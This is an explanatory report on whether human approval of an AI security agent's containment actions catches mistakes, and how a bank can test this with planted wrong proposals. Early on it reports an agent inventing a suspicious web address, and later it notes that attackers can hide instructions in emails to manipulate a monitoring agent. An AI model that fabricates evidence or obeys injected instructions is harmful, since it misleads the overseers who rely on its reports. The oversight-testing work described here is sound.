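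In another case, the companion made up a suspicious web address that was in neither the alert nor any search result. The address looked like the other evidence in the draft. The analyst discovered it was made up by asking where it had come from.

Local knowledge also helped. The companion was unsure about 15 alerts for a tool that connects a computer to the internet through a tunnel, which intruders also use. The analysts closed them as benign because students at the university often set up such tunnels. The bank's analyst might similarly know that the administrator always works on the payments server on the first Tuesday of the month, which the agent may have no way to look up.

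Anthropic collected 52 dangerous coding-agent actions from its own staff's sessions. Employees had refused some of them, while others were flagged only afterwards. Anthropic doesn't say how many were in each group.

No published case seems to describe an approver refusing a mistaken containment on a live network, but such refusals may happen without being reported. When an analyst correctly refuses to isolate a healthy server, the server keeps running, no customer complains and nobody writes an incident report. Refusals can also be wrong. Banstola and colleagues thought either answer was defensible in six of the seven university tickets where the companion's verdict was "malicious" and the analyst's was "benign". The bank could look for its own cases among the requests its analysts refused, but somebody would have to go back and check whether each machine was healthy.

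## Does having to answer for a decision make people check it?

Having to answer for a decision sometimes makes people check it more carefully, but not reliably enough for a firm to count on. In experiments, the effect varies with what people must answer for and who will judge them. Hospitals and a large US health insurer have required second checks or sign-offs for years, and in both cases staff completed the step many thousands of times without doing the independent examination it called for.

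A sign-off rule is meant to work by naming an approver who expects blame if the decision turns out badly. The approver should therefore examine the evidence, find mistakes that a careless person would miss, and refuse the mistaken actions. But an approver may not feel responsible, may feel responsible without checking, or may check and still miss the mistake. Even an approver who finds a mistake may think it safer to approve.

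### Accountability in the flight simulator

Much of the early evidence comes from simulated flying. *Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes the basic task. Eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while they watched a map and several gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments never were.

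On six occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. The students followed these recommendations 3.92 times out of six on average, and only one student never did. Skitka calls following such a recommendation an error of commission. The aid also failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. These misses are errors of omission. A mistaken request to isolate a server can lead to an error of commission, because the analyst has to notice that better evidence contradicts the agent's advice.

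In 2000 Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on whether accountability reduces such errors. According to *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions verified the aid's advice more and showed less automation bias. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) reports that errors of both kinds fell.

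*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* found a similar benefit among 52 students telling friends from enemies in a combat simulation. Students made more mistakes with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable.

Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) made some pilots accountable for their performance on simulated flights in modern, computerised cockpits. This had no significant effect. Whether pilots already felt accountable did seem to matter, but that finding came from an analysis after the fact, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. An extra reminder may have little effect on professionals because they already have to answer for their work. The bank's analyst is a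 professional too, so the pilots are probably a better guide than the students.

### Accountability with AI advice

Kupfer and colleagues ran an experiment with conditions much like those of a sign-off rule. They asked 93 people, mostly students, to choose the best five of ten job applicants for each of two posts, using a dashboard that appeared to score the applicants with AI. Each task contained three planted mistakes, which participants could find only by opening more detailed pages.

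The researchers gave one group basic instructions and warned a second that similar systems make errors. They told a third group that data-protection law required them to verify the scores, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards.

| Group | Detailed pages opened, first task | Right applicants chosen, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 8.3 | 4.10 |
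| Warned about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 |
| Told they were responsible | 10.5 | 4.16 |

Only the warned group opened significantly more of these pages than the group with basic instructions, and the groups' choices didn't differ significantly. The responsible group was more inclined to agree that they had checked the scores because they felt responsible, but their clicks show no significant increase in checking. With about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect, and the task was easy enough that most people did well anyway. Still, the study suggests that a firm shouldn't rely on approvers' own accounts of how carefully they check.

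Money has a clearer effect. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who were asked about small visual details in films. The AI's advice was almost always wrong, and participants could decline to answer. In some conditions they gained ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one.

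In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, much as an agent's request does. Among people who saw the advice, the payments raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14% and the share of questions they declined to answer from 1% to 7%. But people who had the same payments and no AI declined 39% of the time. In an earlier experiment, where people could choose whether to ask the AI, those with money at stake got 16% right if the AI was available and 27% if it wasn't.

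Having something to lose made people more sceptical of bad advice, but the advice still influenced them. The film task is a poor match for security work because participants mostly had to judge their own memory, whereas an analyst can open the original alert. Participants also faced a small fine rather than questions from a manager.

An approval request may weaken the approver's sense of responsibility. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee an autonomous delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI left each person with six, four, two or one action to choose from, and everyone could also reject them all. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

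People with only one selectable action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, and they had decided faster throughout. Those with two, four and six actions did not differ from one another in this way. The single-action version closely resembles a containment prompt such as "Isolate this server: approve or decline?" People using it declined about 3% of the time, and people with more options rejected all of them less than 2% of the time. The single-action group also made better decisions, but only because the AI always recommended the right action until the final crash. The experiment didn't test whether that group would have caught a bad recommendation.

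Giving the analyst a second workable action, such as blocking only the server's outgoing traffic, might preserve some of that sense of responsibility. But Faas and colleagues caution against pseudo-choices, and a gentler action that nobody could sensibly pick would be one.

*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered experiment due to run until December 2027, should provide more direct evidence. It varies whether people are accountable for an AI tool's errors when they use it to forecast demand for a product.

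### What the approver has to answer for

A firm can judge approvers by how they decided or by how the decision turned out. Kupfer and colleagues suggest this distinction might explain their result, because earlier research found that holding people responsible for how they decide improves their performance, while holding them responsible for the outcome doesn't.

In a large forecasting tournament, by contrast, forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over the ten months of the study. The organisers had randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. Answering for reasoning did help forecasters share knowledge more effectively.

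The two findings are compatible if feedback explains the difference. A forecaster eventually learns whether the event happened and can adjust. The bank's analyst often doesn't learn whether an isolated machine was healthy unless somebody investigates. Without an investigation, judging the analyst by outcomes would mean judging only the cases that caused trouble.

Those cases are also lopsided. Suppose the analyst expects ten times as much blame for refusing to isolate a machine that an intruder controls as for isolating a healthy one. If *p* is the chance that the intruder is real, approving is the safer choice for the analyst whenever

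10*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/11 ≈ 9%.

The analyst would refuse to approve containment only if at least 91% sure that the machine was healthy. If the agent's summary makes an intrusion look 60% likely, a quick look at the maintenance calendar would change the decision only if it lowered that estimate to 9% or less. An analyst who doubts that the calendar would do this has little reason to check it. Heavier blame for missed attacks would strengthen the incentive to approve without checking.

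The effect of accountability also depends on who will judge the decision. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountable people often work harder and decide better, but may decide worse if they try to anticipate what a third party would prefer. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which found that accountability helps most when people know about it before they decide and don't know who will judge them. An analyst usually knows that the judge will be a security manager who would much prefer a needless isolation to a breach.

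For containment, it seems better to make analysts answer mainly for the checks they made. An analyst who saw maintenance booked on the calendar and refused to approve containment would then have a defence even if the intruder turned out to be real. This works only if somebody examines the checks, because otherwise analysts will learn what to type in the comment field without doing them.

### Nurses and the second check

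Hospitals have used mandatory second checks for decades, mainly to catch medication errors. In 2016, trained observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. For most medicines, hospital policy required a second nurse to check the order, the dose and the preparation independently, without hearing from the first nurse what to expect. Researchers call a check "primed" when the second nurse has already heard the first nurse's answer, which makes the second nurse more likely to reach the same one.

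The policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Only 36 of these, or 1%, were checked independently. Another 3,296 received a primed check, and the other 231 had an incomplete check or none. If the record had shown only whether a second nurse completed a check, compliance would have appeared to be 93.5%.

| Doses | Errors per 100 doses with a double-check | Errors per 100 doses without a complete one |
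|---|---|---|
| Second check required | 72 | 71 |
| Second check optional | 29 | 37 |

The count includes any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except timing errors, so it includes some errors that could do little harm. Compulsory checks made no measurable difference to the number or severity of errors, but errors were less frequent and less serious when nurses chose to ask for a check, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and working conditions.

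The nurses who asked were more often inexperienced, so some probably asked because they were unsure. They were also less likely to be doing two things at once, which could explain part of the benefit. Still, the result is evidence that a rule alone does not produce the kind of check people make when they are in doubt.

A hospital could respond by requiring the two checkers to work independently. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) tested this in a randomised simulation with 82 nurses and 640 opportunities to detect an error. Independent double-checks caught 77.7% of the errors and single checks caught 66.3%. The whole benefit came from experienced nurses, who caught 63.2% alone and 82.5% in pairs. Nurses with under five years' experience caught 73% alone and 67% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. They did markedly worse as the first of two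 checkers than when they checked alone, apparently because they relied on the colleague who came next. Double-checking added about five minutes to each set of medicines.

Reviewers disagree about what to conclude from studies of double-checking, and the 2026 trial partly supports each side. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found too little evidence that double-checks reduce errors or harm. Only three of the studies they reviewed reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US patient-safety organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that the review mainly showed a lack of good studies. The institute still recommends using independent checks selectively.

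Staff may not know how to check, or may skip most of the steps. In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), a simulation of giving opioid drugs, hospital staff completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026), a systematic review, lists obstacles including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low. It also warns that a documented check may not have been independent or attentive.

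A containment approval resembles the primed check because the analyst sees the agent's finding before being asked whether they agree. The trial suggests that an independent look could help an experienced analyst but might not help a junior one. It also gives a bank a reason to be careful about adding a second approver or a next-day reviewer, because the first approver may then check less carefully.

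Nurses' checks are only partly comparable to an analyst's. A nurse can compare a label with a written order and usually get a definite answer, but signs of an intruder may still be ambiguous after an hour's work. An analyst can usually release an isolated server, whereas an injection can't be undone. The second nurse in Sydney also spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, longer than the bank's analyst has to answer.

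### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, signed off on claim denials. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PXDX system compared each diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that the company accepted for it and flagged mismatches. Doctors then rejected the flagged claims in batches with an electronic signature.

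Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. One doctor rejected 121,000. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters. The executive who developed the system said no doctor or nurse reviewed these cases.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. Cigna declined to discuss in detail the documents that the figures came from. The Hospitalist reported that members later sued in California, alleging that Cigna had failed to investigate claims thoroughly and fairly.

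Cigna held these doctors accountable for speed by sending them a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. Their names were on the refusal letters, but patients seldom challenged them, and Cigna expected only about 5% of refused patients to appeal. The doctors therefore had a reason to be quick and little prospect of having to defend any single decision. A bank that ranks its analysts by the length of their queue would give them the same incentive.

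Approving several isolations together in Microsoft's console is much like signing a batch of refusals, but the bank has a stronger reason than Cigna had to want real reviews. Wrongly isolating a payments server costs the bank money and brings complaints within hours, whereas an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim saves money and leaves the patient with a bill, often for a few hundred dollars. The bank's reason is weaker for laptops, where a mistake inconveniences one employee. An analyst who takes ten minutes over a decision during an attack may also give the intruder time to spread, while Cigna's doctors could have taken that long over a claim without making the patient's position worse.

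### How a sign-off can make things worse

If approvers don't check, a sign-off rule may do harm beyond delaying containment. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, but that requiring them to try makes the algorithm look safe. As a result, he argues, agencies adopt systems they should have rejected and can avoid accountability for the harm.

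Suppose the bank's risk committee would never let the agent isolate payments servers alone, but agrees once it hears that an analyst will approve each case. If the analysts then approve everything, the rule has led the bank to accept a risk it would otherwise have refused.

Green's argument fits containment less well in one respect, because a government agency can often decide a case without an algorithm and lose mainly time and money, while a bank that rejects automated containment must still stop intruders with slower, manual work. A flawed agent could therefore still be better than relying on people alone, but the committee should compare the two on the assumption that approvals catch very few of the agent's mistakes, unless it has evidence that they catch more.

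In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) analysed several well-known failures of automated systems and the media coverage that followed. She found that responsibility can fall on a person who had only limited control over the system. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

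If the isolation at 02:14 was a mistake, the bank's log makes it easy to blame the analyst, whose name appears next to the word "approved". The log doesn't name the engineer who set the confidence threshold, the manager who put one person on the night shift or the vendor whose model misclassified maintenance as an attack. Investigators who stop at the analyst's name will conclude "human error" and leave the agent unchanged, so the same mistake can happen the following week.

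In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argues that auditors often examine an organisation's own system of controls instead of the underlying work, which may be too complex or costly to inspect. Organisations respond by producing whatever the auditors can verify. A bank in that position would improve its approval records, and an audit of those records may not reveal whether anyone had checked the decisions.

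The tendency Power describes is not inevitable. The PCAOB's warning about signed reviews shows that an audit regulator can recognise the problem, and an auditor can examine decisions instead of paperwork by working through old cases again. The tendency persists because recognising the problem and reworking cases both take more work than counting approvals.

### What a brief approval can still do

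Most of the reasonable arguments for sign-off are reasons to keep a record or name a responsible person, and neither requires anyone to approve the action before it happens. Several of the arguments hold even if the approver looked only briefly.

A record lets investigators trace an error, but the software can write most of that record as it acts. So an approver's note adds little unless it gives a reason.

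Sign-off also makes a person responsible, so no one can blame the machine. This is useful, but only if sign-off names the right person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a test called tracing, which requires a link between a system's behaviour and a human who understood it and could influence it. A manager who is responsible only on paper fails the test. The analyst at 02:18 could stop one action but may not understand why the agent proposed it. Whoever approved the agent's permissions had more time to understand them and more power to change them. That person must approve a permission before the bank switches it on, but only needs to do so once.

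Expecting to answer for a decision may deter recklessness. An engineer who must sign for a lower confidence threshold may test it more carefully, and an employee who might isolate a colleague's computer out of spite knows that the log will identify them. The experiments give this reply some support, as does the review that Wilkins cites, which found that accountability helps most when people know about it in advance. The questioning itself can come after the decision. A bank could tell its analysts that someone will pick ten of their decisions each month, including decisions not to step in, and ask them to explain each one. This would work equally well if the agent acted first.

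Records also help with later correction, which a reviewer can do the next morning, as with an emergency change under DORA. A hasty approval can weaken that review if the reviewer takes it as a sign that somebody has already examined the case.

| Reason for a sign-off | Must someone approve each action first? |
|---|---|
| Tracing an error | No, if the software records its evidence and actions |
| Assigning responsibility | No, but someone must approve the agent's permissions first |
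| Deterring recklessness | No, but people must know in advance that they will have to answer |
| Correcting mistakes | No |
| Preventing a mistaken action | Yes |

Preventing mistakes is the only purpose of sign-off that requires approval before the action, and it is the purpose a cursory approval serves worst. Some hurried approvers stop mistakes, as a minority of testers did with the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment. Whether that justifies delaying containment depends on how much harm those mistakes would have done and how much an intruder can do during the delay.

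Prior approval is hard to justify for a laptop, because a mistaken isolation interrupts one person's work for an hour or so and the analyst can reverse it. The case is stronger for the payments server, since the bank can't recover a payment that missed its deadline. But it can't recover stolen customer data either, and the intruder stays connected while a request waits for an answer. The bank should therefore require prior approval only where a mistaken action would do lasting harm, the analyst can check something the agent didn't write, and a few minutes' delay is unlikely to do more harm than the mistake.

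## How can a firm tell whether its approvals are real?

A firm can test its approvals most directly by planting some wrong proposals among the real ones and counting how many the approvers refuse. Other measures, such as the time an approver takes, can show that a review was possible but not that it would have stopped a mistake. However, planted tests need more cases than a small security team can easily supply.

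### Five measures and how each can mislead

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but have little effect. It suggests examining the quality of overrides, how often reviewers escalate cases, near-miss reports, and whether reviewers could change the outcome. For containment, a firm could measure five things.

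| Measure | What suggests a review | How people can game or misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Harder cases take longer | An analyst can leave the request open and do something else, while an expert may need only seconds |
| Evidence opened | The analyst opened a source the agent didn't write | Analysts can click through pages without reading them |
| Refusals and reasons | The reasons cite facts from the case | A good agent earns few refusals, and a quota would produce random ones |
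| Reversals afterwards | Later checks find few healthy machines among the approved isolations | The count is also low if nobody checks |
| Planted wrong proposals | The analyst refuses them and still approves correct ones | Analysts may recognise the tests, or refuse everything |

Review time is most informative at the extremes. An analyst who approves 20 requests in one minute can't have reviewed them all, but spending four minutes on one request is weak evidence of review. Evidence logs are more useful if they show whether the analyst opened the one source that could have exposed the mistake, such as the maintenance calendar. Microsoft's standard log entry doesn't record review time or which sources the analyst opened, so the bank would have to collect both itself.

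Refusals depend on the workplace as well as the reviewer. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which regulates EU institutions' use of personal data, describes a Polish system that sorted job seekers into three categories. Advisers could formally override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this, so a low override rate there would have reflected pressure from managers more than the advisers' judgement.

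Refusals and reversals are more useful when counted together. Suppose the bank checks every containment proposal from the past year and finds that 80 were wrong. Analysts had refused 12 and approved the other 68, which colleagues later reversed. The analysts caught 12 of 80 mistakes, or 15%. This method needs no planted cases, but if the later reviewer repeats the agent's mistakes, the catch rate will look better than it is.

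### A test with 20 wrong proposals

Suppose the bank instead inserts 20 wrong proposals among 200 real ones. Each planted proposal is to disconnect a healthy machine and has a plausible summary in the agent's usual style, but the analyst can check at least one source that contradicts it. The software intercepts the analyst's answer, so approving a planted proposal disconnects nothing. It then notifies the analyst of the test and marks the log entry so that nobody later mistakes it for a real event.

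The approver refuses three of the 20, a catch rate of 15%. If *p* is the approver's true catch rate, the chance of refusing exactly *k* planted proposals is

C(20, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*),

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* proposals from 20. The lower end of the 95% interval is the value of *p* at which refusing three or more would have only a 2.5% chance. The upper end is the value at which refusing three or fewer would have that chance. These work out at 3.2% and 37.9%.

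So the approver might catch as few as one mistake in 30 or more than one in three. If the bank retrained the approver and the next test gave eight out of 20, the improvement could still be luck, because a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear about 15% of the time if the training had done nothing. The first test does rule out the possibility that the approver catches most mistakes, since an approver who did would almost never miss 17 of 20.

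| Wrong proposals planted | Refused | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 3% to 38% |
| 40 | 6 | 6% to 30% |
| 100 | 15 | 9% to 24% |
| 200 | 30 | 10% to 21% |

Using ten times as many planted proposals would narrow the interval to a little under a third of its width. The calculation assumes each proposal is a separate test. The bank would learn much less from twenty versions of the same maintenance mistake, because an analyst who recognised one would probably recognise the rest.

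The bank also has to look at how many of the 200 real proposals the approver refused. An approver who refused 15% of all proposals at random would catch about three of the 20 planted ones and refuse about 30 real ones. If this approver refused only six real proposals, the three catches are better evidence of judgement, though somebody should check whether those six refusals were right.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose the same kind of measure for important decisions at AI companies, namely the share of deliberately flawed proposals from agents that staff override. They note that outside testers have planted failures to test the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind them. Anthropic used the same method when it planted the dangerous command, but on hired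 testers rather than its own reviewers.

### Experience from airport screening

Airports have far more experience with planted tests. Their threat image projection systems insert a recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the scans of real passengers' bags, usually 1–4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener checks the scan again with the projection removed.

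Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They calculated the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences instead of chance. When the average detection rate was below 90%, it took roughly 100 projections per screener to reach 0.7, the usual minimum for a first indication. As detection improved, scores bunched near the top, and reaching 0.7 took up to 189 projections. A score that affects someone's job should ideally have a reliability above 0.9, which took 357 to 728 projections in six months. No screener saw that many in the last half-year.

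A bank would struggle to match this. If it had 4,000 real containment proposals a year and planted wrong ones at the airport's rate of 2.9%, it could run about 120 tests. That is enough for a useful estimate for the whole team, but six analysts would get only 20 tests each. The bank should therefore use the results to judge the approval process, not to rank or punish individuals.

Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on projected images were more likely to find the real items, but detection was lower in the covert tests, at 79%. Similarly, a bank's analysts who refuse 60% of planted proposals may not stop 60% of the agent's real mistakes. Year-to-year changes in the refusal rate are probably more reliable than the rate itself.

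One reason for the gap may be that some projections look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners on 600 images. About one image in six contained a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to the rest of the tray. Poor alignment made threats slightly easier to find. Without it, the airport's miss rate would have been an estimated 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Planted security proposals therefore don't have to be perfect, but they shouldn't arrive on a predictable schedule.

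Planting threats also helps screeners notice them, because people are worse at noticing things they rarely see and projections make threats less rare. Planted proposals could similarly help people reviewing an agent that is nearly always right. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because a bag either contains a projected gun or doesn't, whereas experienced analysts can disagree about whether a login is suspicious. The bank should therefore plant only proposals that several analysts, given all the evidence and enough time, agree are wrong.

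### Which actions should wait for a person

If the tests show that analysts catch few mistakes, the bank can improve the evidence they see and test them again. It can also stop asking them about actions where their answer makes little difference. The EDPS paper recommends that organisations presume a system is deciding by itself when people rely heavily on its suggestions. A bank whose analysts catch 15% of mistakes should therefore decide, for each kind of action, whether it would let the agent act alone.

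| Kind of decision | Example | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and easy to undo | Isolate one laptop, or lock one account overnight | No individual approval | It expires unless someone renews it, and a reviewer checks a sample the next day |
| Broad or hard to undo | Isolate a payments server, or lock a whole department's accounts | An analyst checks a source the agent didn't write, then decides | Someone outside security operations reviews every case |
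| A change to the agent's permissions | Let the agent isolate servers | An independent function tests and approves it | The bank repeats the planted tests and recovery drills |

Many narrow actions can add up to a broad one, so the agent also needs a limit on how many machines it can isolate in a few minutes. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies, warns that attackers could hide instructions in phishing emails to manipulate an agent that monitors email. An attacker who could manipulate a security agent in a similar way might use it to shut down the bank. However, the limit can also slow the containment of ransomware, which can spread to many machines in minutes. The limit should be higher for laptops than for servers.

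Setting locks to expire keeps a mistaken one from lasting for days unreviewed, but it could also let an intruder back in. Shortly before a lock expires, the software should therefore ask a person whether to extend it. Permissions can expire too. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes a case study of Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy. In CodeBuddy, approval to edit files lasts for one session, and a suspicious command needs fresh approval even if the user has already approved that type of command.

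The bank also has to test that it can undo each action. It could isolate a spare server with the same network settings as the real one, release it, and time how long the payments software takes to work again. An action belongs in the "easy to undo" row only if the bank has successfully undone it in a test. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency includes kill switches, rollback and restoring the last known safe state in its standard for government agents.

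### The server and the account at 02:14

Under this scheme, the agent would take two limited actions immediately, at 02:14. For 30 minutes, it would block all the server's connections except those that payments need, and it would lock the administrator's account until 08:00. The bank would have approved both actions in advance, on condition that another administrator can still log in. A one-hour lock would be too short, because an intruder's access token can last that long. The real administrator could end the lock early by phoning and proving their identity.

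The analyst would then only have to decide whether to isolate the server completely. Before approving or refusing, they would check the original alert or the maintenance calendar and record one fact from it.

If nobody answers by 02:19, the partial block stays in place and the software calls a second person. An intruder could still misuse the connections left open for payments, so the bank could authorise the agent in advance to isolate the server fully if it detects data leaving or the intruder reaching another machine. At 02:40 the software would prompt for a decision on extending the partial block, which would otherwise lapse at 02:44.

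The next day, someone outside security operations would review the actions taken on the server and the account. They would also review a random sample of the night's automatic laptop isolations, starting from the original evidence rather than the agent's summary. Each step would leave a record that the regulator, auditor and insurer could use for different purposes.

| Step | For the regulator | For the auditor | For the insurer |
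|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the agent's permissions | Independent approval of the change | The approver, date and test results | Evidence that the bank intended automatic shutdowns |
| Limited actions at 02:14 | The time containment began | An entry under the agent's own identity | The alerts that pointed to an attack |
| Decision on full isolation | Who decided, and how quickly | The source the analyst checked | Why isolation was necessary |
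| Expiry, renewal or release | How long services were restricted | The reason for any renewal | When the outage began and ended |
| Next-day review | The assessment after an emergency change | A second decision to compare with the first | Findings on whether there was an intruder |
| Planted tests and recovery drills | Evidence that the bank tests its procedures | The catch rate and the number of tests | The measured recovery time |

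### Which official advice asks for proof?

Recent guidance largely agrees on where to put human approval. ASD (July 2026) recommended requiring it for high-impact or sensitive actions, and starting with lower-risk uses before giving agents more autonomy. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the earlier joint guidance recommends approval wherever mistakes would have serious consequences, such as in system resets. IMDA's list includes high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions. A scheme that lets software isolate a laptop but requires a person to approve isolating a payments server fits all of this guidance.

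The guidance differs more on whether organisations should prove that the approval works. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) has the clearest request. It includes regular "anomaly injections", with a record of how accurately and quickly each operator responds. It also includes error-detection rates, a maximum workload per shift, periodic tests of operators without the system's help, and audits of a sample of decision logs, for example 10%. But the checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and is explicitly not for formal compliance assessments, so the bank could copy it but doesn't have to.

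IMDA wants organisations to regularly audit whether human oversight is effective. It suggests three indirect indicators: how often people override the agent, how fast they respond, and which reviewers' decisions differ markedly from everyone else's. It warns that a low override rate or short response times may indicate rubber-stamping. They may also indicate a good agent and an experienced team. If most of the team approves without reading the evidence, the outlier could be the one person who reads it.

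IMDA suggests denying an agent's action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. That is sensible for payments but would be risky for containment, because it could leave an intruder connected.

In *Human review*, the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, expects organisations to log overrides with reasons, give reviewers manageable caseloads, and document a testing plan with a sampling method, sample size and target accuracy. It also suggests "mystery shopping" as an option to consider, where organisations give reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful.

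Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, explain why regulators might hesitate to demand tests. A checklist can easily confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have had training, but not that anyone would notice a wrong output. An experiment can show whether staff notice, but it needs specialists, and its results may not hold in another workplace or after a software update. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer. Article 14 of the AI Act could allow either approach, and without concrete standards a firm could defend almost any arrangement after the fact.

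Repeated testing matters because reviewers' skills can decline. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of AI weakens the critical judgement that oversight requires. They recommend rotating staff, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding pauses at important points. A bank could test for a decline by occasionally giving analysts the raw evidence without the agent's verdict and comparing the results from year to year.

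### Cost, disruption, lawsuits and rare disasters

A bank of this size can spare the time for this work. If each of the 120 planted proposals takes half an hour to prepare and four minutes to answer, the tests take 68 hours a year. Reviewing a 10% sample of 4,000 actions for ten minutes each adds another 67 hours. These figures are assumptions, and the first year would take longer because engineers have to build the system that intercepts the answers. A small firm with 100 proposals a year couldn't run enough tests to learn much. It could instead ask its MDR provider for test results from the provider's own analysts, who handle many customers' alerts.

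A stronger objection is that a planted proposal during a real attack wastes the analyst's time when they have least to spare. EDPS limits such tests to times when they won't harm operators' performance or affect individuals, so the bank should suspend them automatically once an incident begins. An analyst might also refuse a genuine isolation, thinking it is a test. To prevent this, the software could record the refusal, reveal that the proposal is real and ask the analyst to confirm.

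Analysts who know about the tests may also be more careful than usual. Pistillo and colleagues think such tests probably overstate how well reviewers detect real problems. If the bank tests all year at unpredictable times, any extra care at least becomes routine.

The results could also hurt the bank in court. If the agent wrongly cuts off a customer's business, the customer's lawyer could use a report showing that analysts catch 15% of planted mistakes. A bank that never tested would have no such report, but it would also struggle to show that its approvals protected anyone. The bank would be in the worst position if it knew about the 15% and did nothing, so before the first test it should decide which result would lead it to change the process and who has to act. It can then show what it did about a bad result.

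Neither sampling nor planted tests deal well with rare, severe errors. If one of the year's 4,000 actions is a disaster, a random 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing it, so the scheme has someone review every action on a server and samples only actions on laptops. Planted tests cover only the mistakes their designers thought of. The bank can use a copy of its systems to rehearse some disasters, such as a proposal to isolate every domain controller at once. A rehearsal would show whether the analyst refuses and how long recovery takes if they don't, but not how likely the agent is to make such a proposal.
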